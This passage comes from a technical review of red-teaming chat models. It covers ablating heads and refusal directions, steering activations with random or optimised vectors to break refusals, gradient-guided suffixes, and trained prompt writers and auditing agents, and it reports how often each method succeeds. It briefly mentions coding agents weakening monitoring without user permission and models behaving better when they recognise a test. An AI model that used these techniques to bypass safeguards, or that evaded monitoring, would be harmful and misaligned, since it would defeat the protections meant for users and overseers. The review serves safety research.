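1. Ablate the candidates on prompts that played no part in selecting them. Use at least two replacement methods, because the results can differ as much as they did for Zhou and colleagues.
2. Ablate the candidates together, and then measure the other components again to look for backups.
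3. Read the answers, or use a judge model, to check that the model really complies with harmful requests and has not just changed its wording.
4. Test harmless prompts too. If the model also fails on those, the ablation has probably caused general damage.
5. Compare the result with the removal of random sets of the same size from the same layers.

Random removal is most useful in the last step. If the chosen components had nothing to do with refusals, there would be only a 1% chance that removing them would do more damage than removing any one of 99 random sets.

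Random sets matched only on the number of components can make the comparison too easy. Most components do very little, so any set that damages the model in general will also beat most random sets. Gong and colleagues therefore searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the real set in depth and in the damage they caused. Removing these sets did not reveal the backup heads, which ranked above other heads only 40% of the time on average. This is good evidence that the backups respond to the loss of the three heads in the real set, and not to damage in general.

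Developers can also use random removal in training to make safety depend less on a few heads. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models to refuse harmful requests with a random half of their heads switched off at each step. After this training, removing the most important heads weakened safety much more gradually. Four kinds of attack had succeeded 38% to 100% of the time before the training, and afterwards they succeeded at most 2% of the time in three of the models and at most 21% in the fourth.

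## Steering a model's activations in random and chosen directions

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations, and the tester chooses the vector's length and direction. Short random vectors usually leave a chat model's behaviour almost unchanged, but long ones sometimes make it answer harmful requests, even though they barely move the activations along the direction that researchers have linked most closely to refusals.

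### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They used a method called difference of means, which subtracts a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones. This gave one candidate direction for each layer and token position, and they kept the one that best controlled refusals on separate prompts. Ablating this direction at every layer made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones.

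Averaging removes most of what varies from prompt to prompt, but it keeps everything that differs between the two sets. If the harmful prompts are also shorter, the direction will partly encode length. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) split one such vector, computed from unsafe and safe answers, into several components with distinct meanings. Some were related to rejecting requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour.

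Later work found that refusals depend on more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for sets of perpendicular directions whose combinations with non-negative weights also control refusals. These combinations form a cone. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, but the larger cones contained more directions that worked poorly, especially in small models.

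Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one refusal direction, the activations in later layers also had a smaller component along a second, perpendicular direction. They therefore searched for refusal directions that did not affect each other, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four of these together suppressed refusals more often than ablating the difference-of-means direction did.

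*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of requests the model cannot carry out. The directions for these kinds differed, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones.

Even five dimensions are a small part of a 4,096-dimensional space. A random vector's component in those five is typically 3.5% as long as the whole vector.

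### Why short random pushes do so little

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that moved a model's activation gradually from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output barely changed most of the way, then switched at a boundary. Untrained models did not have these stable regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models.

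How far an activation can be pushed before it leaves its region depends on the direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations in an early layer towards a chosen direction without changing their length, and measured how far the activations near the end of the model moved. Some directions came from pairs of prompts that differed in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In Gemma 2 9B, rotating towards the gender or wealth direction moved the later activations further than rotating towards random directions, at every angle and for most of the 30 test prompts.

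They also tested mixtures of two directions. Let x and y be the push along each direction, as a fraction of the push that would be enough on its own to cause a set amount of change. They fitted the mixtures that caused the same change to the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

A mixture works as well as a pure direction if p is 2 but needs a longer push if p is higher, which suggests that the pure directions have a special role in the model. The average p was 2.42 for the concept directions and 2.03 for random ones. At 2.42, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 6% longer than either direction alone. The result for random directions mainly checks the fitting method, because a mixture of two random directions is another random direction.

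These experiments measured how much the activations changed, not whether the model became unsafe. They explain why short random pushes do little, but a push long enough to leave the stable region could still cause a failure.

### Long random pushes can break refusals

The strongest evidence that random steering can be dangerous comes from Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*. They tested three chat models on 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, all of which the models refused without steering. For each request, they steered each model with 1,000 random vectors, one at a time. They added the vector at the middle layer, to every token of the prompt and the answer except special formatting tokens.

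Each vector's length was 0.75 times the average activation's length for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.5 times for Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering at this strength lowered Llama's accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU by less than 1%. Random steering produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time on Llama and 3.8% on Qwen. Llama's rate ranged from 0.1% for sexual content and economic harm to 13% for fraud.

Another model, Qwen3-8B, judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe. The researchers checked 100 answers it had marked as harmful and disagreed with six. The true rate for Llama may therefore be nearer 4.3%, or higher if the judge missed some harmful answers.

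The effect depended on the layer and the length of the vector. On a single request for bomb-making instructions, steering Llama worked best at layer 16 of 32 and much worse in late layers. When the vectors were twice as long as the activation, 18% of random ones made Llama comply. For Falcon3 7B, the rate on this request never exceeded 3%, because longer vectors made its answers incoherent. The paper's summary gives an overall range of 1% to 13%, while the paper's first version, from September 2025, gave 2% to 27%.

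Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Many of these directions correspond to a recognisable concept, and developers use them to control style or topic. The 1,000 features tested were about as dangerous as random vectors. The paper's text gives the same overall rate of 4.6%, although a figure caption gives a range of 4.5% to 5.6%. This comparison may understate the features' danger, because the researchers added them at layer 19, where steering tends to work less well than in the middle layers. Under identical conditions, features succeeded on the bomb-making request 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random vectors.

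The most effective feature represented verbs such as "might" and "could", and it broke 35 of the 100 refusals. The paper's text gives 353 as the number of features that broke at least five refusals, but a figure caption gives 668. I think 353 is more plausible because it is closer to the count for random vectors, 387, and the text gives both kinds of vector the same average success rate.

Gu and colleagues found much higher rates when they compared random noise with gradient-guided search on 100 AdvBench requests. They gave both kinds of perturbation the same mean and spread as the activation's values, so each was about as long as the activation vector. They chose the search direction by computing the gradient of the loss on a compliant opening, such as "Here are steps to make a bomb", and keeping only the sign of each component.

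| Model | Random noise, best layer | Gradient, best layer | Random noise, any layer | Gradient, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 41% | 82% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 45% | 74% | 89% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 69% | 64% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (base) | 55% | 73% | 96% | 100% |

The last two columns count a request as broken if the attack worked at any layer, so each request gets about 30 attempts. With a 10% success rate per layer, 32 independent attempts would break 97% of requests. The best-layer figures are also higher than a typical layer's, because Gu and colleagues picked the layer after seeing the results. The longer noise vectors, different requests and different judge probably also contribute to the gap between the two papers.

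The gradient only doubled the success rate on Llama Instruct at the best layer, and did slightly worse than random noise on the base model. These results don't show that random noise is nearly as efficient, because a perturbation as long as the activation is so large that both methods often succeed. Recording the shortest perturbation that works would be more informative, as with image classifiers.

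### How random steering might work

Each activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so adding a random vector 0.75 times as long as the activation typically moves it along the refusal direction by about 1.2% of the activation's length (one standard deviation). If this movement alone caused the failures, a 4.6% failure rate would mean that the model typically stops refusing once the activation moves about 2% of its length against the refusal direction, or 1.7 standard deviations.

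The push is much larger by other measures. Adding a vector of this length at right angles to the activation turns the activation by 37 degrees and makes it 25% longer. The next layer's normalisation then removes the extra length, which leaves everything the activation already contained, including any signal for refusal, at 80% of its usual strength. The push also causes small changes along thousands of other directions, which later layers may combine.

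Korznikov and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. They argue that steering interferes with the calculations that produce a refusal, based partly on their finding that it works best in early and middle layers. They also measured the overlap between the refusal direction and the 30 most harmful features. The average cosine was 0.027, not much above the 0.016 that is typical of random directions. The three most harmful features had cosines of 0.005, −0.022 and −0.015, so they did not all push the same way along the refusal direction. The researchers did not measure the overlap for random vectors.

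Other results in the same paper suggest that the direction matters. If only the length mattered, and results on different requests were independent, about 1% of the features would have broken no refusals. But 18% broke none, and one broke 35.

Korznikov and colleagues also averaged 20 random vectors that had made a model comply with the bomb-making request. Finding 20 such vectors usually took 100 to 500 tries. The team scaled the average to the usual length and tested it on the other 99 requests, where it produced about four times as many harmful answers as ordinary random vectors. The rate of harmful answers rose from 5.7% to 63.4% on Falcon3 7B, but the method did not increase the rate on Qwen 2.5 32B.

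An average of 20 unrelated random vectors is also a random direction, so the successful ones must have had something in common. Suppose each has a cosine of 0.027 with some shared direction, which is typical of the top 10% of random vectors. Averaging cancels much of what they don't share, so the average has a cosine of about 0.12 with the shared direction, nearly eight standard deviations above the mean for a random vector. The shared direction need not be the refusal direction, and Korznikov and colleagues did not compare the two.

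Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that when a steering vector is built to change a behaviour, its effect on safety depends on its overlap with the refusal direction. Steering Qwen 2.5 14B towards "self-awareness" raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple attack prompt raised it to 80%. In five of six models, one such attack succeeded more often when the vector pushed against the refusal direction and less often when it pushed along it, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model showed no clear relationship, and its reported p-value implies a sample of only about nine vectors.

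Li and colleagues then removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. In the five larger models, this reduced the vectors' average effect on attack success by only about 15% to 25%. Overlap with the refusal direction can therefore predict the damage well without causing most of it. A vector that opposes the main refusal direction may also oppose others that the researchers did not remove. Later layers may also recreate the removed movement along the refusal direction.

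In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) later used gradients to learn which direction to remove. They rewarded refusals of harmful requests and penalised both changes to the vector's intended effect and new refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three steered behaviours and seven kinds of prompt.

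| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The edited vectors kept most of their intended effect, and the protection extended to three kinds of attack not used in training. In a test on one model, removing two directions instead of one reduced attack success slightly further but cut the intended effect by more than half.

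Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm comes from a separable part of the steering vector. But in both Qwen models, attacks succeeded less often with the edited vectors than with no steering, so the edit must have done more than undo damage. Removing a direction from a vector can add a component that it didn't have before. For example, if a steering vector v is at right angles to the refusal direction u, removing the direction halfway between v and −u leaves a vector halfway between v and u, which now pushes the model towards refusing. The results are therefore good evidence that developers can make steering safer, but weaker evidence about why the original vectors did harm.

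None of these experiments shows whether random vectors break refusals through overlap or through general disruption. Researchers could find out by repeating the test by Korznikov and colleagues with three changes:

| Change | If overlap causes the failures | If general disruption causes them |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the refusal direction from each random vector | Most harmful answers disappear | The rate stays about the same |
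| Push only against the refusal direction, by 1% to 2% of the activation's length | Many refusals fail | Almost none fail |
| Steer with the original random vector, but reset the movement along the refusal direction to its normal value in every later layer | Most refusals return | Refusals return only if the disruption works by weakening the refusal signal |

The third change matters because both explanations could be partly right. A random vector could disrupt the calculations that normally produce the refusal signal, even if it doesn't overlap with the refusal direction at the layer where the tester adds it. Researchers should also repeat the first and third tests with a cone of several refusal directions, since removing one may leave others in place.

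### Finding directions with gradients

A tester who knows which behaviour to look for can use gradients to improve on the difference of means. Wollschläger and colleagues start from a random direction r and adjust it to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

- Ablating r should make the model answer harmful requests.
- Adding r should make it refuse harmless ones.
- Ablating r should leave its answers to harmless requests unchanged.

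After each step, they rescale r to a length of 1. Ablating the resulting directions broke refusals about as well as ablating the difference of means, and subtracting them from the activations worked better on average than subtracting the difference of means. The optimised directions also did less damage. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common false beliefs, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 normally, 52.8 without the difference-of-means direction and 56.7 without the optimised one.

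This approach finds only the behaviour that the tester specified. Mack and Turner proposed a method without a target behaviour in 2024, in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. It looks for the direction v that causes the largest change in a later layer:

maximise ‖z(h + Rv) − z(h)‖ over all v of length 1.

Here h is the activation at the steered layer, R is the length of the push and z is the activation at the later layer. For a very short push, the best direction is the one that the layers in between amplify most. But short pushes may not leave the stable region, so the tester also has to try larger values of R.

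The score measures change rather than harm, so the tester has to read the steered model's answers to learn what each direction does. A direction that produces nonsense can score as high as one that reveals a hidden behaviour. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim had a similar problem in preliminary work, when their search for directions with a high value of p found some that did not otherwise behave like features. A direction that does produce failures can also help estimate how often they occur, because the steered model can serve as a proposal for importance sampling.

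### Directions that the model never uses by itself

An optimised direction may work through a pathway that the model doesn't use on real prompts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this problem, with examples in which a model completes a sentence with the right name or recalls a fact.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every prompt, but if it became negative, the model would comply with any request. Neither number controls refusals in normal use. Suppose a tester ablates the direction (1, 1)/√2. On a harmful request, this changes the activation from (1, 0) to (½, −½). The second number is now negative and the model complies, so the tester may wrongly conclude that the model normally uses this direction to decide whether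 to refuse.

The difference of means avoids this mistake. In the example, the second number never varies, so the difference of means gives the direction (1, 0), and ablating that direction has no effect. A gradient search could easily find the misleading direction, because it optimises for whatever changes the answer. This is a reason to trust the difference-of-means direction more as a description of how the model works, even when an optimised direction breaks refusals more often.

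Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it would include some intuitively correct explanations. They attributed the practical examples partly to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Both sides can accept testing whether real inputs move the activations along the direction and whether behaviour changes when the activations move this way.

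Wollschläger and colleagues tried a version of this test. They took a refusal direction that was independent of the difference-of-means direction and used gradient-guided search to find suffixes for harmful prompts. The search rewarded suffixes for making the model comply and for reducing the activations' component along this direction. The suffixes reduced that component and made the model comply 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. Prompts can therefore reduce the component along this direction. But because the search also rewarded compliance, other changes in the activations could have caused some of the failures. The result also doesn't show that ordinary prompts, without optimised suffixes, change the activations in this way.

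Prompts probably can't reproduce most steered activations exactly, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, while an activation can vary almost continuously. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) refers to this problem in its title. A failure found by steering still matters for safety if some prompt produces an activation close enough to cause the same failure.

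How much this matters depends on what an attacker can access. Someone who can download the model's weights, or use a steering service sold by a company, can change its activations directly, so an unused pathway is still a weakness. Korznikov and colleagues used one such public service to steer Llama with a feature for "brand identity", and the model wrote a scam email after adding a note that it was not really going to write one. If users can only send prompts, a failure found by steering may not be reproducible, so the tester should look for a prompt that causes it.

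### Random vectors as controls

Random vectors are often more useful for comparison than for finding failures. Korznikov and colleagues found that Llama gave harmful answers 0% of the time without steering and about 4.6% of the time when steered with either benign features or random vectors. Most of the danger therefore came from adding any long vector. Without the random vectors for comparison, the benign features themselves would have seemed dangerous.

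The tester should match the control to the vector under test in layer, tokens and length. Even then, an isotropic vector may be too weak a control. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so an isotropic vector differs from a steering vector in more than its meaning. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore also built controls from real activations, by averaging the differences in activations between 30 random pairs of texts. These controls resemble difference-of-means vectors but do not correspond to any chosen concept. Their average p was 2.05, close to the 2.03 for isotropic vectors, so subtracting real activations does not by itself explain the higher values for concept directions.

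A random control can also reveal a problem with the method under test. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an experiment by Gurnee, who replaced a model's activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. This changed the model's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original, so the reconstruction's errors were not harmless.

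Ablation needs a different control from steering. Ablating a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically removes a component only 1.6% as long as the activation, so ablating almost any direction along which activations vary strongly will have more effect. A fairer control is to ablate a direction unrelated to refusals along which the activations have as large a component as they do along the direction being tested.

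One random vector is not enough for a comparison, because vectors of the same length can differ greatly in their effects. With 99 random vectors, a tester can check whether the chosen vector has a larger effect than all of them, as with random sets of components. If the tester tried 30 candidate directions and kept the best, the fair comparison is with the best of 30 random ones. For an optimised direction, the tester can repeat the optimisation after shuffling which prompts are labelled harmful. If the new direction breaks refusals just as often, the original result reflects the power of the search rather than anything specific to harmful requests.

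## Red-teaming with sampled prompts and with guided search

Random noise can be drawn equally from every direction, but there is no similarly neutral way to sample prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. Testers who choose prompts "at random" therefore draw them from a much narrower pool, and they can't find failures that occur only outside that pool.

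### Where sampled prompts come from

Many published comparisons of chat models use a fixed benchmark. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that these benchmarks typically contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and that some researchers test on as few as 40. If a model fails on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is 42% to 58%. That interval applies only to prompts like those in the benchmark, and most benchmark prompts are short, repetitive requests in English.

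Fixed benchmarks also go out of date. Anthropic points out that their prompts can end up in new models' training data, and that models can become so capable that a test no longer measures what its designers intended.

Prompts from user traffic show which failures users encounter, but the results depend on which users are sampled. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports how often coding agents weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. A judge model found severe cases in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from SWE-chat and 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from the research lab Transluce. At the SWE-chat rate, the Transluce sessions would have contained about 70 cases.

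Testers can't collect traffic for a model before its release. They can replay messages that users sent to an older model, but in a long conversation the later messages respond to the older model's answers, which the new model might not give.

A language model can instead write the prompts, in any number and on any topic. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave a model the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and sampled 500,000 different questions. A chatbot with 280 billion weights answered them, and a classifier marked 3.7% of the answers as offensive. That opening largely determined what the test could find. It produced questions that might start a casual conversation, so the 3.7% doesn't measure how often the chatbot gives offensive answers to users who ask about other things.

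### What steers a guided search

Guided searches differ in the feedback they use and in the access to the model they need.

| Feedback | How the search uses it | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain sampling) | Draws every prompt from the same pool | The model's answers |
| A judge's score | Rewrites the prompts whose answers came closest to failing | The model's answers |
| Output probabilities | Prefers prompts that make a chosen bad answer more likely | The probability of each token |
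| Gradients | Estimates which token swaps would help most, then tries them | The model's weights |
| Rewards for a second model | Trains that model, by reinforcement learning, to write prompts that cause failures | The model's answers to many prompts |

Testers can use output probabilities to measure a search's progress before it finds a failure. If rewriting a prompt raises the probability of a bad answer from one in a billion to one in a million, the tester can measure the increase, even though neither prompt is likely to produce that answer in a thousand samples. With a judge that only labels answers safe or unsafe, the tester would see no progress until the first failure.

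In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), Transluce used this signal to train "investigator" models. An investigator receives a target answer and writes a prompt to elicit it. Its training rewards prompts that make the answer likely, with extra terms that favour fluent and varied prompts.

Testers usually care about a behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm, that a model could express in many ways. Transluce developed a lower bound on how often a prompt produces such a behaviour. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a Transluce co-founder explains that rewards for very rare behaviours are too sparse to learn from, and that the bound gives a smoother signal by using answers from a separate proposal model.

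The simplest bound of this kind is the probability of a single failing answer, since a prompt's query risk can't be lower than that. The tester can have another model write a failing answer, calculate how likely the tested model is to give it, and search for prompts that raise this probability. A low value is not evidence of safety, because the model might give a different failing answer. According to Transluce's profile in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the lab used its bound to train agents that write realistic prompts for open models, including Llama 4 and Qwen 2.5.

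Small technical choices can change how often a gradient-guided search succeeds. Beyer and colleagues ran the same search on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable settings. Its success rate ranged from 71% to 85% when the model had a system message (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and was 47% without one. HarmBench, a benchmark from 2024, standardised the attacks and the scoring to make comparisons fairer, but many researchers kept writing their own versions of each attack.

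### What direct comparisons found

Perez and colleagues also trained their question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding questions that led to offensive answers. The share of offensive answers rose from 3.7% to over 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". Most of the increase came from different ways of asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. With a stronger penalty for departing from the model's original style, the questions were about as varied and effective as those of paid human testers.

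*No Offense Taken* (2023) describes a similar experiment with smaller models. The share of offensive answers rose from 1.7% with sampled questions to 69% with the most effective trained writer. Self-BLEU, a measure of how much the questions' wording overlaps, rose from 37 to 59.

A more recent comparison, *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested five open chat models on three tasks. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user wrongly objects, the second how often it forgets a preference the user mentioned earlier, and the third how often it produces a specified harmful text. The table shows average success rates across the five models.

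| Source of the test messages | Abandons a correct answer | Forgets a preference | Produces harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | 4.4% | 25.0% | – |
| Untrained writer, told the aim | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Writer trained on the model's answers to ordinary prompts | 10.4% | 0% | 14.5% |
| Writer trained by reinforcement learning on the task | 45.1% | 19.3% | 77.0% |

The last row uses whichever of two versions worked better on each model, so it slightly overstates how well guided search did, but guided search was still far ahead on the first and third tasks. The fixed benchmark for the first task dates from February 2024. Models released within a year of that date almost never failed it, but guided search showed that they still had the weakness.

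On the second task, the fixed benchmark had a higher average failure rate than the search. It caused failures in 35% to 40% of cases on three of the models but only 5% on the two largest, where the search reached 13% and 16%. The benchmark had only 20 cases, so 40% is eight failures, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 64%. It also needed only 20 conversations per model, while the search needed a few thousand queries. Testers should therefore try existing prompts first.

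### Searching for kinds of prompt

A search for individual prompts may find failures that depend on wording no user would choose. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead searched for categories of prompt, each a short description such as "the query is in Chinese and asks about family roles". One model wrote categories and a second wrote prompts to fit them. Both had learned from 1.4 million public user prompts. A third model scored how badly each of the tested model's answers violated a principle, such as not supporting illegal behaviour. Each category's score was the average over 16 prompts.

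The researchers compared random categories with two guided searches. One trained the category writer by reinforcement learning. The other collected the prompts with the worst answers, asked a language model what they had in common, and sampled new prompts from that description and from parts of it. Each method could send up to 102,400 prompts to the model under test. The table shows the highest category score each method found. Higher scores mean worse violations.

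| Model | Principle violated | Random categories | Reinforcement learning | Common features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No advocacy of AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No support for illegal behaviour | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No advocacy of AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No support for illegal behaviour | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
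| GPT-4.1 Mini | No religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

The scoring model was trained on pairs of answers, so only differences between scores for the same principle are meaningful. If one answer scores 3 points higher than another, the scoring model gives it a 95% chance of being the worse violation. Both searches clearly beat random sampling, but the scores don't measure what share of the answers were violations.

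Some of the best categories in such searches consisted of prompts that openly asked for bad behaviour. The researchers ran further searches with a filter that gave the lowest possible score to any prompt that asked for it too openly, and these searches still found failures. When asked for predictions about the distant future, Llama 3.1 8B often wrote that AI would rule or eliminate humanity. When asked for an essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about its childhood in China.

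Rahn and colleagues compare the random baseline to simulating a deployment. Categories also let a tester relate a search result to a failure rate in use. If a category makes up a share s of real traffic and the model fails on a fraction f of its prompts, the category contributes s × f to the overall failure rate. For example, a category that covers one prompt in 100,000 and has a 30% failure rate causes three failures per million prompts. The tester can estimate f by sampling prompts from the category and s by classifying real traffic. The overall rate can't be lower than the product, but it can be much higher if the model also fails in other categories.

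The 77% success rate in the earlier table does not provide such a minimum, because it is a value of f for prompts from a trained writer, and the share of those prompts in real traffic could be practically zero.

### Agents that audit a model in conversation

Auditing agents are language models that test another model by talking to it and adapting to its replies. Anthropic released an open-source tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025. Its agent plays the user and simulates the tools the tested model can call, and Petri then scores and summarises the model's behaviour. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit, took over Petri's development in May 2026.

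Petri searches within each conversation, but the conversations start from a library of scenarios, so its coverage is limited like a benchmark's. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. It also made the conversations more realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The failure rate depends on which scenarios the library contains, so it doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use.

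Tests on models with planted failures give some evidence that auditing agents work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents that Anthropic tested this way. One uncovered a model's hidden goal, as Anthropic had previously asked teams of human researchers to do. This agent could also inspect the model's internals, so its success is not evidence that prompting alone is enough.

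### When a search keeps finding the same failure

Training a prompt writer only to maximise its success rate does not reward it for varying its prompts. If one approach works 52% of the time and another 40%, the writer gets the highest average reward by always using the first. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the writers usually settled on one pattern. On the first task, this was an abrupt claim that the model's last answer was wrong, which succeeded 51.6% of the time.

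In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested several remedies on GPT-4 Turbo. They gave each prompt writer 654 goals it had not seen in training, each specifying a kind of unsafe answer. The diversity scores measure how much the prompts differed from one another in overall meaning and in style.

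| Training of the prompt writer | Diversity | Diversity of style | Answers judged harmful | Answers that met the stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% | – |
| Reward for harmful answers only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| Added reward for novelty | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
| Separate goal for each prompt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| Separate goals, and reward for differing from earlier attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% | 3% |
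| Separate goals, and reward for differing in style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

The last two methods recovered about 60% of the untrained writer's overall diversity, while most answers still counted as harmful. But diversity scores can be misleading. Prompts written with the novelty reward scored four times as high as those from plain reinforcement learning, yet they still looked much alike to human readers.

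*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that training several specialised writers and storing many kinds of successful prompts covered more kinds of failure than reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. But *PIPETTE* (2026) shows that writers can earn diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies, even after they stop finding new ones. Its method keeps a growing list of known strategies and rewards a prompt for differing from them only if the prompt also succeeds, because otherwise the writer could earn the reward with broken text.

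Some developers train the tested model against the prompt writer at the same time, which might force the writer to keep finding new approaches. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), this delayed the narrowing of attacks, but the advantage had disappeared by the 24th round of training. A related paper, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), argues for tracking the distribution of attacks as well as their success rate. A simpler remedy is to train several writers on different examples. Huang and colleagues found that writers trained this way settled on different patterns, though some patterns worked poorly on the full set of tests.

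Failures found by search can also be specific to one model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the attacks its trained red-teamer found against one model did not always work well against others. If a tester searches for failures in model A and then tries the prompts that caused them on model B, model B may look safer only because nobody searched for its failures.

Testers have several ways to keep prompts natural. Perez and colleagues penalised departures from the original writer's style, and Beutel and colleagues penalised long prompts, because real users are more likely to write short ones by chance. Rahn and colleagues trained only the category writer and left the prompt writer unchanged, so the search could not tune the wording of individual prompts. This is the most direct protection against strange wording, but the search can still choose an unusual combination of topic, language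 and format.

### When a search exploits the judge

A guided search optimises for the judge's verdict, so it also finds cases the judge gets wrong. The last three rows of the table from Beutel and colleagues show a version of this problem. The reward in those rows combined a general check for harmful content with a check that the answer met the stated goal. The general check was easier to satisfy, so the prompt writers mostly optimised for that. As a result, their success rate was 79% to 89% on the general check but only 3% to 15% on the goal check.

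Even without guided search, repeated sampling can make a failed attack look successful because of the judge's errors. Researchers often count an attack as successful if the judge flags at least one of the sampled answers. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% for 10 safe answers and 63% for 100.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured the effect of such errors by multiplying each method's success rate by the share of flagged answers that were really harmful. In one comparison, this moved the method that samples many random variations of each prompt from first place to last. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each harmful behaviour instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged answer has an independent 50% chance of being really harmful, five of them will include at least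 one real failure 97% of the time. Collecting more answers helps less if the judge keeps making the same mistake, so someone should also read a sample of them.

### Why many random tries can rival a clever search

In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) studied five search methods and found that one step of improving a prompt took 35 to 392 times as much computation as sampling one more answer. Researchers usually ran all the steps before sampling a single answer. Running fewer steps and sampling more answers achieved the same results with as little as a hundredth of the computation. Only one of the five methods clearly and consistently improved its prompts. The others may have succeeded largely because they got a new answer at each step.

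The number of answers sampled per request can also change which model looks safer. After a gradient-guided search on 100 harmful requests, Gemma 3 1B gave harmful answers to 20% of them when sampled once, compared with 37% for Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 answers per request, the figures rose to 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama. Gemma's risk was lower on average but spread over more requests.

Differences in risk between prompts also explain why attack success often grows steadily with the number of tries. For one prompt with query risk p, the chance of passing k independent tries is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the average of this chance over many prompts can shrink much more slowly, as a power law, if enough of the prompts have very small risks. The share of prompts that have never failed after k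 tries is roughly the share with a risk below 1/k, because most prompts with a risk well above 1/k have failed by then and most with a risk well below it have not.

Suppose that for one model, the share of prompts with a risk below p is p^0.3, which makes the average risk 23%. The table compares this model with one whose risk is 23% on every prompt.

| Tries per prompt | Prompts that have never failed, equal risks | Prompts that have never failed, spread of risks |
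|---|---|---|
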